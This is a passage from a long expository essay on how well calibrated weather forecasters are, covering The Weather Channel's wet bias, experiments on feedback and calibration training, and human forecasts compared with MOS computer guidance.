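Physicians also don't normally write down a probability for every patient alongside the base rate and have it scored later. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, which could push their estimates upward. Rain forecasters can fairly be called "among the best calibrated professionals", but the comparison reflects differences between jobs as much as between people. Even forecasters who gave reliable probabilities of rain at single points in St. Louis set the chance of rain somewhere in the area much too low on average.

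### The Weather Channel's 20%

A better comparison is between organisations that forecast the same event. The Weather Channel, a cable network and website, also published rain probabilities for 12-hour daytime periods, and its forecasters could see as easily as the government's whether it had rained. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006, copying them from the website every day because they were not archived.

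The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90% but poorly calibrated at the low end. When it gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. This was its most common same-day forecast, used on 4,930 of 17,338 occasions. Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was about 9 percentage points in the warm season and 3 in the cool season.

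This large error lowered the skill score surprisingly little. Replacing every same-day forecast of 20% with 5.5% would have raised skill only from about 36% to 40%. A company that tracked its overall skill could easily have missed the problem, which would have been obvious on a reliability curve.

The better known of two explanations for the Weather Channel's bias toward predicting rain comes from the statistician and journalist Nate Silver. In an article quoted by Curry (2012) in *the weatherman is not a moron*, he argues that viewers don't mind a fine day after a forecast of rain but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecasts had no bias "we'd probably be in trouble". In another passage, quoted by the economics website Econlib, Silver calls the bias deliberate and attributes it to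 economic incentives. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) reports that AccuWeather, another commercial forecaster, also predicted too much rain, while the National Weather Service's forecasts were closer to what happened.

Simple arithmetic shows how unequal costs could produce this bias. Suppose that unexpected rain costs a broadcaster *a* in lost goodwill and an unnecessary hint of rain costs *b*. If the real chance of rain is *p*, adding the hint pays when

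*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

At a 5% chance of rain, *a* must be more than 19 times *b*. This is plausible because a dry day after a 20% forecast hardly looks like a mistake, so *b* may be close to zero. Raising 70% to 85% would gain the broadcaster much less, because viewers already expect rain at 70%. The theory therefore predicts a large bias at low probabilities and little in the middle of the range, which is roughly what Bickel and Kim found.

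Bickel and Kim themselves suggested a more mundane cause. The Weather Channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest changes to the other numbers needed to match the new description. It counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, so it seems to have treated those probabilities as nearly equivalent. This would also cause errors at low probabilities, and it would explain why the Weather Channel used 10% so much less often than 20%.

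Rose was a source for both accounts, since he explained the editing procedure to Bickel and Kim and made the remark to Silver about getting into trouble. His remark is good evidence that people at the company saw an advantage in a wet bias, but it does not show how much of the bias was deliberate. The larger bias in summer doesn't settle the matter, because picnics and isolated thunderstorms are both more common then. The two causes could also have worked together, because a company worried about unexpected rain had little reason to fix a program that overstated the chance of rain.

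### A test from later forecasts

If resentful viewers were the main cause, the bias should have lasted as long as viewers went on resenting rain. The later study allows a partial check. These are the figures for forecasts of the next day:

| Forecaster and period | Season | Average probability | Frequency of rain | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Cool | 22.9% | 21.5% | 39% |
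| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Warm | 26.2% | 19.8% | 19% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | Cool | 24.8% | 21.6% | 42% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | Warm | 22.5% | 21.8% | 33% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | Cool | 20.1% | 21.8% | 47% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | Warm | 18.9% | 22.0% | 36% |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | Cool | 27.6% | 30.7% | 44% |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | Warm | 26.0% | 32.4% | 31% |

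The Weather Channel's summer bias had almost disappeared, although its winter bias had grown. The samples cover different stations, and the researchers collected the later forecasts closer to the event, so the skill figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the company could have changed its software or procedures in those few years, whereas viewers are unlikely to have become more tolerant of summer rain. CustomWeather, a San Francisco firm that forecasts for 24-hour periods, gave rain too little probability, so commercial forecasters don't always have a wet bias.

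Regional tables by Bickel, Floehr and Kim for the same years also show a smaller error. It rained after 17% of the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts in the Southeast (*TWC Southeast*), 18% in the central states (*TWC Central*), 16% in California and Nevada (*TWC West*) and 14% in the upper Midwest (*TWC East North Central*). These figures pool forecasts from one to nine days ahead, so we can't compare them directly with the earlier 5.5% for same-day forecasts. But the error had probably shrunk by the time Silver's readers learned about it in 2012.

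There is firmer evidence that concern for the audience distorted the Weather Channel's use of 50%. The company avoided that number, and Bickel and colleagues report that it did so intentionally, believing people would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But a 50% forecast is quite informative, because it is more than twice the usual chance of rain. In its forecasts eight or nine days ahead, which human forecasters rarely changed, the Weather Channel often said 60% instead. In the Southeast tables, rain followed 66% of its 50% forecasts but only 48% of its 60% forecasts, so the policy misled readers who took the numbers at face value.

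### Local television

Studies of local television don't show a general wet bias either. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) covers about a year of forecasts in Oklahoma City from three television stations, a newspaper and the National Weather Service. Only two of the media sources gave rain probabilities that the researchers could score. Others used pictures of clouds or phrases such as "kind of crummy".

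Both sources had a dry bias. When they forecast a 0% chance of rain, it rained about 12% of the time. The bias grew with lead time, because the forecasters moved towards zero for later days instead of towards the base rate, as they should have. A week ahead, it rained slightly more often after one source's 0% forecasts than after its 20% forecasts. Two sources in one city cannot represent American television, but they show that broadcasters who depend on viewers don't always exaggerate the chance of rain. The bias might exist because viewers like a promise of good weather for the weekend, or because nobody was checking the forecasts. Brooks and colleagues note that the public could find almost no information on how good these forecasts were.

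These comparisons count against the idea that frequent, quick feedback is enough to make forecasters well calibrated. All the forecasters predicted rain day after day and could soon see whether it fell, yet some were much worse calibrated than others, in different directions. The comparisons don't show that incentives made the difference, because the National Weather Service also had a proper scoring rule, routine verification and forecasters who set the probability directly, while the Weather Channel's forecasters worked through a program that could alter their numbers. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so an inability to judge probabilities is an unlikely explanation for its forecasters' errors at 20%.

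### When safety is at stake

Misses and false alarms differ more in the harm they do when the weather is dangerous, because a missed storm can kill someone and a false alarm is mostly a nuisance. Joslyn, Pak and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, cite earlier work in which forecasters overforecast when safety was an issue. In their experiment, ten atmospheric science students decided whether to issue advisories to small boats around Puget Sound for winds above 20 knots. The students issued too many advisories when the chance of such winds was below 10%, and too few when it was above 90%.

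A chart showing the probability of high winds reduced both errors. The students issued advisories 38% of the time with the chart and 45% without it, though this overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. Caution about boating accidents could explain the extra advisories at low probabilities, but not the missing ones at high probabilities. The students may have had trouble judging how likely high winds were without the chart. They also received the same pay whatever they decided, so the experiment is weak evidence of how forecasters behave when they will be blamed for a miss.

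Nichols's 1890 argument implies that an advisory issued at a 10% chance of high winds is not necessarily a forecasting error. Forecasters are badly calibrated only if they believe the chance is 10% but tell boaters it is 40%. If they publish the probability separately from the warning, they can issue the warning as a precaution and still report the probability honestly.

*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a survey of 689 National Weather Service forecasters. Even among these government forecasters, about half were affected by how they thought the public interpreted their rain probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and others moved them towards the base rate. These opposite errors partly cancel when an office pools its forecasts, so its record can look well calibrated even if many of its forecasters are not. That is a good reason to follow Dickey's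 advice and keep a separate record for each forecaster.

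## Experiments on whether feedback and practice produce calibration

Dickey expected forecasters to become better calibrated if they drew reliability graphs from their own records. The routine rain forecasts are a poor test of this because offices that began scoring their forecasts also gained practice at making them, and the weather changed from year to year.

The best-known field experiment is Murphy and Daan's *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts* (1984). It compared the first and second years of the Zierikzee forecasting project in the Netherlands, before and after the forecasters received feedback on their performance. Later researchers consider it evidence that calibration feedback helps professional forecasters.

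Murphy and Daan put feedback and experience together in their title, and a comparison of two years cannot separate them. By the second year the forecasters had seen their results, but they had also spent a year giving probabilities. The difference between the years is therefore a sum:

Change = effect of feedback + effect of practice + effect of different weather + chance

A forecaster can stop overforecasting just because the weather changed. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities for an event average 25% in each of two years. If the event happens on 20% of occasions in the first year and 25% in the second, the average forecast is too high only in the first year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing.

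A comparison group would have solved most of this problem. Half the forecasters could have received feedback after the first year while the other half waited. Both halves would have had the same extra practice and similar weather, so the difference between their improvements would have been the effect of feedback, apart from chance. Such a comparison is hard to arrange among colleagues who see and discuss one another's forecasts. Without it, the Zierikzee results are evidence for the combined effect of feedback and practice.

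### Rain somewhere in St. Louis

Researchers can also ask practised forecasters an unfamiliar question. If years of forecasting rain teach a general ability to state probabilities, the forecasters should stay well calibrated on the new question. If that practice teaches something specific to the official forecast, their calibration should get worse.

In the winter of 1972–73, 14 forecasters at the National Weather Service's St. Louis office answered both kinds of question. For each of three successive 12-hour periods, they gave their usual forecast, which was the average chance of measurable rain at a point in the metropolitan area. They also gave the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges, the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges, and the share of the area they expected to get wet. Winkler and Murphy collected 771 sets of these eight numbers, about five-sixths of them from five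 forecasters.

On the familiar question, the forecasters' probabilities averaged 22.9%, and rain fell at the average gauge 22.7% of the time. This match shows only that they had no overall bias, but their reliability curve was also good, though their low probabilities were slightly too high and their high ones slightly too low. On the area question, their probabilities averaged 24.0%, while rain fell somewhere in the area in 33.2% of the periods.

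The forecasters should have given the area a higher probability than any point in it, even without knowing the outcomes, because rain at any gauge counts as rain in the area. The area probability can equal the largest point probability only if it always rains at that point when it rains anywhere in the area. Yet the forecasters made the two equal in 89% of the sets. In nearly 8%, they gave the area a lower probability than one of the points inside it, which cannot be correct.

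The size of the gap follows from this relationship:

average point probability = area probability × expected share of the area that gets wet if it rains anywhere

When it rained on any of the St. Louis gauges that winter, it rained on an average of 68% of them. Dividing the forecasters' 22.9% by 0.68 gives about 34%, very close to the observed frequency. The forecasters evidently knew how often to expect rain at a given point, and only needed to allow for rain that fell on only part of the city.

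Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, noticed the inconsistency before they had the rainfall records. They could find it without feedback because the forecasts contradicted one another. They concluded that the forecasters misunderstood the probabilities, most likely the area probability.

The St. Louis results may mean that good calibration did not transfer to a new question, even one about the same rain in the same city at the same hours. This is an inference, since the experiment did not measure learning. Winkler and Murphy suggested only that feedback and experience might correct the error. Another possibility is that some forecasters copied the point forecast across the page. They had the definitions in front of them on every response sheet, but they had to fill in 24 numbers during a working shift, and in three-quarters of the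 sets they wrote the same number eight times.

### The same question in Rapid City

A repeat of the experiment makes the St. Louis result look less general. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts for a Forecast Area*, ran the repeat in Rapid City, South Dakota, in the summer of 1974. They chose the site because the Black Hills make rain there patchier. Nine forecasters, who had no training in the new questions, produced 222 sets of forecasts for the next 12 hours, for an area with a network of ten rain gauges.

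The Rapid City forecasters' area probabilities averaged 35.6%, and it rained somewhere in the area in 40.5% of the periods. With 222 periods, chance would typically move the observed frequency by about 3 percentage points, so a 5-point gap is weak evidence of bias. The 9-point gap in St. Louis is about three times what chance would typically produce there. Almost all of the Rapid City error was in the night forecasts, which averaged 29% against an observed frequency of 38%. The day forecasts averaged 42% against an observed 43%. The forecasters gave the area a lower probability than one of its points in only five sets.

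Forecasters can therefore do fairly well on a question they have not practised. The terrain around Rapid City probably helped. When it rained anywhere there, only 30% of the gauges recorded rain on average, so nobody familiar with the area would confuse rain at a particular point with rain somewhere in the area.

The wording may also have helped. In St. Louis, the forecasters estimated the share of the area that would get wet. That share always equals the average point probability, so estimating it gave them no reason to think about how point and area probabilities differ. In Rapid City, they estimated the share that would get wet *if it rained anywhere*, which is the number that connects the two probabilities. Murphy and Winkler don't offer this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in season, people and lead time, so it is only a possibility.

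The Rapid City forecasters made a different kind of error at a gauge in Hill City, in the Black Hills. They gave rain there an average chance of 17%, but it fell in only 11% of the periods. They had no guidance for that gauge and little experience of forecasting for single points in the hills. Murphy and Winkler expected feedback to improve these forecasts. A summer's record would show the forecasters that they were overestimating the chance of rain at Hill City. They would learn more slowly from gauge readings that the probability of rain somewhere in an area cannot be lower than the probability at a point within it.

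### From rain to temperature

Temperature forecasts are further from the question that forecasters have practised. A public forecast of "63 to 67 degrees" doesn't require the forecaster to give a probability that the temperature will fall inside the range. Between August 1972 and March 1973, four forecasters at the Denver office added these probabilities. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes them as men aged 47 to 57 with an average of 26 years in weather forecasting, though fewer than six of those years had involved probabilities.

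Each forecaster began with his median, the temperature he thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Two of them then chose ranges to match fixed probabilities. They used further even-odds judgments to divide the temperatures on either side of the median, which gave them one range with a 50% chance of containing the temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance. The other two started with ranges of 5°F and 9°F centred on the median and stated how likely the temperature was to fall inside each.

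The forecasters who chose their own ranges did well. In 132 forecasts, their 50% ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time and their 75% ranges 73% of the time. The forecasters with fixed ranges were overconfident. In 122 forecasts, they gave the 5°F range an average chance of 60%, and it contained the temperature 46% of the time. They gave the 9°F range 80%, and it contained the temperature 66% of the time. In samples this small, chance typically moves the frequencies by about 4 points. That could explain the small errors of the forecasters who chose their own ranges, but is unlikely to explain the two 14-point errors of those with fixed ranges.

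| Question | Forecasters | Average probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, rain at a point | 14 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| St. Louis, rain somewhere in the area | 14 | 24.0% | 33.2% |
| Rapid City, rain at a point | 9 | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| Rapid City, rain somewhere in the area | 9 | 35.6% | 40.5% |
| Denver, range chosen to hold 50% | 2 | 50% | 45% |
| Denver, range chosen to hold 75% | 2 | 75% | 73% |
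| Denver, 5°F range | 2 | 60% | 46% |
| Denver, 9°F range | 2 | 80% | 66% |

Murphy and Winkler noted that people in many laboratory experiments had been more overconfident than even the fixed-range pair, and attributed the difference to the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology. That knowledge may explain why professionals were better calibrated than laboratory volunteers, but it does not explain the difference between the two pairs. The fixed-range pair's medians missed the temperature by 3.6°F on average, while the published averages imply about 4.0°F for the well-calibrated pair. The overconfident pair was therefore, if anything, slightly better at forecasting temperature.

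Forecasters given fixed ranges had more trouble than those who chose their own, which is also odd if calibration transfers. Stating the probability that the temperature will fall within a given range is formally the same task as stating the probability of rain, which these forecasters had done for years. Those who chose their own ranges had a less familiar task, but they only had to judge whether two outcomes were equally likely and never had to express their confidence as a figure such as 60%.

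The two forecasters who used fixed ranges could have found better probabilities in their own past errors. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and average 3.6°F in size, about 42% of them are smaller than 2.5°F and about 68% are smaller than 4.5°F. Those are the chances that a 5°F or 9°F range contains the temperature, and they are close to the observed 46% and 66%. Someone with a record of those errors could have made these forecasts nearly unbiased without knowing any meteorology.

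Only two men used each method, though, so the difference may come from the men themselves. One pair may have been more cautious, for example. Having the pairs swap methods halfway through could have separated the effect of the method from that of the person.

### Training in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can control who receives feedback, what it contains and when it arrives. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with comprehensive feedback after each session. The questions tested general knowledge, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants improved a good deal, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

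*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that the reliability term of the Brier scores fell from 0.015 to 0.005 for the 12 people in the longer course. Their overconfidence, the amount by which their average probability exceeded the percentage they got right, fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0.

Even a perfectly calibrated person would get a reliability score of about 0.005 on 200 answers sorted into six groups, from 50% to 100%, because chance moves the observed frequency in each group. The trained participants' final score was therefore about as good as the test could detect, which may partly explain why later sessions added so little.

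Koriat and colleagues suggest that the participants had learned to adjust their numbers in a simple way, such as saying 80% where they would once have said 90%. People can learn this from one table of 200 answers. Such an adjustment would also explain how people could learn from questions with unrelated answers, when Keren's account implies they should learn little from them.

Practice alone seems to improve calibration much less than practice with feedback. In an experiment in *Reasons for Confidence*, volunteers answered three successive sets of ten questions without feedback, and their reliability terms were 0.014, 0.017 and 0.014. Thirty questions is a short trial, but the trained participants made most of their gain after a single round of feedback.

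A weather forecaster does not necessarily need a long career to become well calibrated. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instructors and students made many short-range probability forecasts in the weather laboratory. Even the inexperienced ones were reliable and skilful, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always. *Weather Forecasting as a Learning Tool in a Large Service Course* (2013) reports that the skill of students who made daily forecasts for a university course levelled off part of the way through, as it had in an earlier study of meteorology majors. Prizes introduced halfway through one semester had mixed effects at best. The course measured accuracy rather than calibration, but its results give no sign that forecasters keep improving with practice.

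### Outcomes and calibration tables

In laboratory experiments, learning outcomes alone does little to improve people's calibration, although the usual explanation of weather forecasters' calibration relies on their learning outcomes promptly. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Simple outcome feedback had hardly any effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration, but in a single step rather than gradually.

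Feedback also changed how people used the probability scale. Those who received feedback on their performance switched from two-digit to one-digit probabilities, and those shown their calibration or resolution used fewer different values. Using fewer values makes a forecaster's record easier to interpret, because 55 forecasts spread over 30 different probabilities leave only one or two outcomes for each. But it could also hide real differences between occasions.

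Learning outcomes one at a time can even do some harm. In experiments on forecasting inflation, people tended to guess too high. Learning the outcome after every judgment reduced that bias but made their forecasts more erratic, enough to cancel the benefit.

A rain forecaster could make the same mistake. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% on each of a long series of similar days. A forecaster who says 70% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster reacts to each result, saying 80% after a wet day and 60% after a dry one. If successive days are independent, it rains 70% of the time after either forecast, so both forecasts are badly calibrated and the expected score worsens to 0.22. The second forecaster treated each outcome as evidence about the right probability when it was mostly chance.

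The distinction may help explain why monthly scores did not quickly correct overforecasting in the Weather Bureau's 1965 trial. But nobody compared similar offices with and without reliability curves, so the laboratory evidence on this point is stronger than the Bureau's records.

Training can improve the calibration of ranges as well as single probabilities. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004) asked people to give ranges for the next values in a series of numbers, much as the Denver forecasters did for temperature. The participants were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. The two Denver forecasters who used fixed ranges might well have improved too if someone had shown them their results.

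### Better calibration without feedback

Koriat and colleagues also improved calibration without telling participants how well they had done. In their main experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, and the reliability term fell from 0.022 to 0.005. The improvement was roughly as large as that from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training course.

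In a follow-up with 200 volunteers, people who wrote one reason in favour of their chosen answer remained as overconfident as before. Those who wrote one reason against it became better calibrated, with the reliability term falling from 0.015 to 0.009. A group that wrote one reason of each kind also improved, but possibly by chance. Overconfidence therefore seems to come partly from neglecting contrary evidence, and not just from translating a feeling of doubt into the wrong probability.

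This weakens the inference that weather forecasters are well calibrated because they get feedback. They may be well calibrated in part because their work makes contrary evidence hard to ignore. For example, a forecaster who expects rain may have a chart on the desk that points to a dry day. None of these experiments tested this explanation on meteorologists, but seeing such evidence could make someone well calibrated even if they had never seen a reliability curve.

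### How far the training carries

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Koriat and colleagues add that it did not help with some questions answered in the same format but on different subjects. If the participants had learned what 70% means in general, the subject should not have mattered.

The result makes more sense if they had learned how far to adjust their confidence on one kind of question. The right adjustment depends on how overconfident a person already is, which varies from task to task, so an adjustment learned on one task can worsen calibration on another. When 70 intelligence analysts took a commercial calibration course, they became better calibrated at stating ranges, where they had been overconfident. On questions with two possible answers, they had been underconfident and became more underconfident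 after the course. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

Feedback can thus improve calibration within one or two rounds, but a forecaster may need a separate record for each kind of question. The Denver forecasters who used fixed ranges needed to lower their temperature probabilities by about 14 points. The same cut would have made rain probabilities that were already reliable too low.

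## Computer models and what human forecasters add to them

The overconfident Denver forecasters could have used a record of past errors to correct their temperature ranges. At about that time, the National Weather Service was starting to make similar corrections by computer. In January 1972 it began sending its offices rain probabilities from a statistical program that compared a physical model's past forecasts with the weather that followed. Such guidance may be the real reason weather forecasters are well calibrated.

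It cannot explain the earliest public rain forecasts, however. *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) reports that until April 1969 human forecasters at a national centre produced the guidance for the first 12-hour period and gave rain a chance of either 0% or 100%. Yet in the first year of public forecasts, the typical western station's forecasts for "today" comfortably beat the base rate. Local forecasters knew from the guidance whether the centre expected rain, but they had to choose the probabilities between 0% and 100% themselves.

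### How a computer forecasts the weather

Numerical weather prediction is the calculation of future weather from the present state of the atmosphere and the laws of physics. The calculation needs a starting value for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at every point of a grid. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites cover only some of those points, so the computer starts from its own previous forecast for the present hour and adjusts it towards the observations. In the simplest case the rule is

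starting value = previous forecast + weight × (observation − previous forecast)

If the previous forecast was 10°C, a thermometer reads 12°C, and the two are usually about equally accurate, each gets a weight of one half and the starting value is 11°C. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation. The computer then calculates how fast each value is changing, uses those rates to estimate the values a few minutes later, and repeats the process until it reaches the hour it is forecasting.

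The first computer forecasts, made in 1950 on a 30-ton US Army machine called ENIAC, used a single equation on a grid of 19 by 16 points. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, explains the method. The equation states that air keeps its total spin as it moves:

D(*ζ* + *f*)/D*t* = 0

Here *ζ* is the air's spin relative to the ground, *f* is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation, and D/D*t* is the rate of change following the moving air. At each step the machine calculated how the wind would carry the spin. From that it calculated the change in height of a pressure surface midway up the atmosphere at each grid point, and used the new heights for the next step. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute.

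The meteorologists compared their four forecasts with the weather only by eye. Lynch later recreated the forecasts and scored them. Only one clearly beat a forecast of no change when scored by the average size of the error, but three did when scored on pressure gradients, which matter more to the weather. The original forecasts were encouraging enough that weather services were using numerical forecasts within about five years.

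A single model run gives one possible future but doesn't show how likely it is. Small errors in the starting values also grow with time. Forecasting centres therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting values, or combine several models, and call the result an ensemble. If 14 of 20 runs produce rain at a given place, the raw chance of rain is 70%. This figure can be badly calibrated, because all the runs may share the same faults.

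### Turning model output into probabilities

The usual remedy is model output statistics, or MOS. *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024), a study from the Mount Washington Observatory in New Hampshire, credits the term to a 1972 paper by two National Weather Service meteorologists, Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry.

To make a MOS equation for rain in Seattle tomorrow, a meteorologist collects several years of a model's one-day forecasts for Seattle and notes whether it rained after each. The outcome *x* is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The equation might be

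*p* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (forecast humidity) + *b*₂ × (forecast upward motion) + …

A computer finds the values of *b* that give the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score on the past cases, which is the average of (*p* − *x*)². Each day it puts the latest model output into the equation and gets a probability.

Murphy and Winkler give the simpler example of how often measurable precipitation occurs when the model predicts 80% relative humidity. If it rained on 120 of 300 such days, the forecast is a 40% chance of rain. If the model regularly overestimates humidity in Seattle, rain will have followed predictions of 80% humidity less often there, so the forecast probability will be lower.

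The equations also produce less confident forecasts at longer range, without anyone having to judge how much less confident they should be. If rain follows a wet model forecast 70% of the time one day ahead but only 45% of the time three days ahead, separate equations for the two lead times will give probabilities of about 70% and 45%. The Oklahoma City broadcasters, who relied on judgment, did not make this adjustment correctly.

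An older method called "perfect prog" fits its equations to observed conditions and then applies them to the model's forecasts as if the model were always right. Dallavalle and Dagostaro's graphs show an obvious improvement in the guidance for maximum temperature after MOS replaced this method in August 1973, especially in the cool half of the year.

MOS has the same two limits as any correction based on past records. A rare event may have too few past cases to fit a reliable equation, and a new version of the model can make the old cases misleading.

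### Forecasts before and after seeing the guidance

Murphy and Winkler tested how far forecasters relied on the first MOS rain probabilities. From December 1972 to March 1973, nine experienced forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle gave each probability twice. They wrote down a number after examining everything except the MOS guidance, then looked at the guidance and gave a final number, which became the official forecast. The Great Falls office forecast for five places and the Seattle office for two, each time for three 12-hour periods.

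When the guidance differed from their own probabilities, forecasters moved towards it by an average of 18% of the way in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle. A forecaster who had said 30% and then saw guidance of 80% would typically have moved to about 40%.

The Seattle forecasters do not seem to have made this adjustment mechanically. The guidance averaged 42.8%, while their original forecasts averaged 34.9%. Moving a fifth of the way toward the guidance every time would have raised their average by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by only 0.2. They apparently gave the guidance less weight when its probability was higher than theirs, or when the disagreement was large. This was sensible, because the guidance scored worse than they did.

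In Great Falls the guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters. Seeing it changed the forecasters' final scores very little, improving them in Great Falls and worsening them in Seattle. The Seattle forecasters were better calibrated than the guidance and the Great Falls forecasters were worse calibrated, though there were few cases at many of the individual probability values.

These forecasters evidently did not get their calibration by copying MOS. The guidance probably influenced forecasters more in ordinary work than in the experiment, as Murphy and Winkler recognised, because in the experiment they saw it only after forming an opinion. The early equations also dealt poorly with mountains, which strongly affect rain in both regions, so forecasters had good reason to discount them. The forecasters had presumably studied the physical model's charts before giving their first number,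 so that number would have drawn on computer output even though it was independent of the MOS probabilities.

### How the human margin narrowed

A decade later, the forecasters' advantage depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. Murphy and Brown (1984) found that human rain forecasts were generally more skilful than the guidance 12 to 24 hours ahead and about equal to it at 36 to 48 hours. Results for temperature were similar, but for cloud amount the guidance was better at every lead time. Over the previous decade, the guidance had improved at least as much as the human forecasts.

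Later comparisons depend heavily on which guidance the forecasters are compared with. Dallavalle and Dagostaro found that local forecasters consistently beat the official guidance for maximum temperature from the late 1960s to 2004. For minimum temperature, their advantage was very small in the warm season and shrinking in the cool season. But the "official" guidance was whatever the verification software collected, not the best available. From 1993 to 2002 it came from one ageing model, although forecasters could often also see newer guidance, so some of their apparent advantage may have come from better computer models.

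Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, set a harder standard by averaging the MOS forecasts from four models. They used forecasts for 30 US cities from July to early November 2003:

| Source of the forecast | Average temperature error | Brier score for rain | Temperature error on days of large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service forecasters | 2.35°F | 0.094 | 3.64°F |
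| Average of four MOS forecasts | 2.29°F | 0.090 | 3.48°F |
| Most accurate single MOS forecast | 2.56°F | 0.093 | 3.63°F |
| Least accurate single MOS forecast | 2.68°F | 0.101 | 4.18°F |

The forecasters clearly beat each individual MOS forecast for temperature, but not the average of those forecasts. For rain, two of the four models gave slightly better probabilities than the forecasters. The differences are small, and Baars and colleagues report no significance tests.

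Averaging helps for a simple mathematical reason. For any set of probability forecasts of the same events,

Brier score of the average = average of the Brier scores − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

The four MOS forecasts had a mean Brier score of about 0.096, and the average of the four forecasts scored 0.090. The difference of 0.006 implies that the individual probabilities typically lay about 8 percentage points from their average. Averaging cancelled part of that disagreement and needed no meteorological judgment.

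The same arithmetic shows that a forecaster who scores slightly worse than the guidance can still be useful. Giving the human forecasts a small weight in an average with the guidance would have lowered the guidance's Brier score further if the two typically differed by more than about 6 points. A computer can also combine the forecasts. *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts* shows that doing so was more accurate than using the human forecasts alone.

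*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Baars and Mass, 2005) extended the comparison to a full year at 29 locations. The averaged MOS forecasts matched or beat the human forecasts at nearly every location. Giving more weight to models with better past records improved the averaged forecasts further.

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, found much the same at a national office whose forecasters had access to most of the world's leading models. Novak and colleagues scored forecasts of at least an inch of rain in the next day using the threat score, which is Gilbert's tornado score without the allowance for luck. Over two decades the forecasters beat the two main American models by 20% to 40%. From 2008 to 2012 they beat the European model by 5% to 15%.

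In 2012, however, the forecasters did no better than an automatic forecast that blended many models and corrected the models' usual errors. The automatic forecast was ready about an hour earlier. It did as well as they did even on rainfall of three inches, where one might have expected human judgment to count for more.

For maximum temperature, the office's forecasters had errors 4% to 5% smaller than MOS's, even when they issued their forecasts four hours before the MOS forecasts came out. But a bias-corrected European ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters at five to seven days ahead.

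Between 1993 and 2012, the office's yearly rainfall scores correlated strongly with those of the two American models it used, at 0.91 and 0.88. This fits the view that most of the forecasters' skill comes from the models, but doesn't prove it, because a year of unusually predictable storms would raise the scores of both. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart's finding that a simple regression did about as well as forecasters also supports this view.

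Most of these comparisons measure accuracy rather than calibration. Novak and colleagues scored single values for precipitation and temperature, without probabilities, and a total Brier score combines calibration with resolution. In all of the comparisons, forecasters could consult the guidance before deciding, so a small margin over the guidance does not show how well calibrated they would be without it.

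### Unusual weather

Average scores can hide the occasions when a forecaster is most useful. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* compares two imaginary forecasters working from real 1993 MOS temperature forecasts. The first does little more than adjust the MOS forecast by 1°F in the right direction. The second leaves it alone whenever it is within 10°F of the actual temperature and forecasts perfectly on the remaining days. The first forecaster reduces the root-mean-square error by 17.4%, but gives the public almost nothing of practical use. The second reduces it by only 11.1%, despite removing every serious mistake.

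Real forecasters seem to have some of the second forecaster's ability. When forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center changed a MOS temperature by a small amount, they reduced the error by about 5%. When they changed it by 8°F or more, which they did infrequently, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. The comparison was again with MOS from a single model, so part of their success could have come from seeing other models that disagreed with it.

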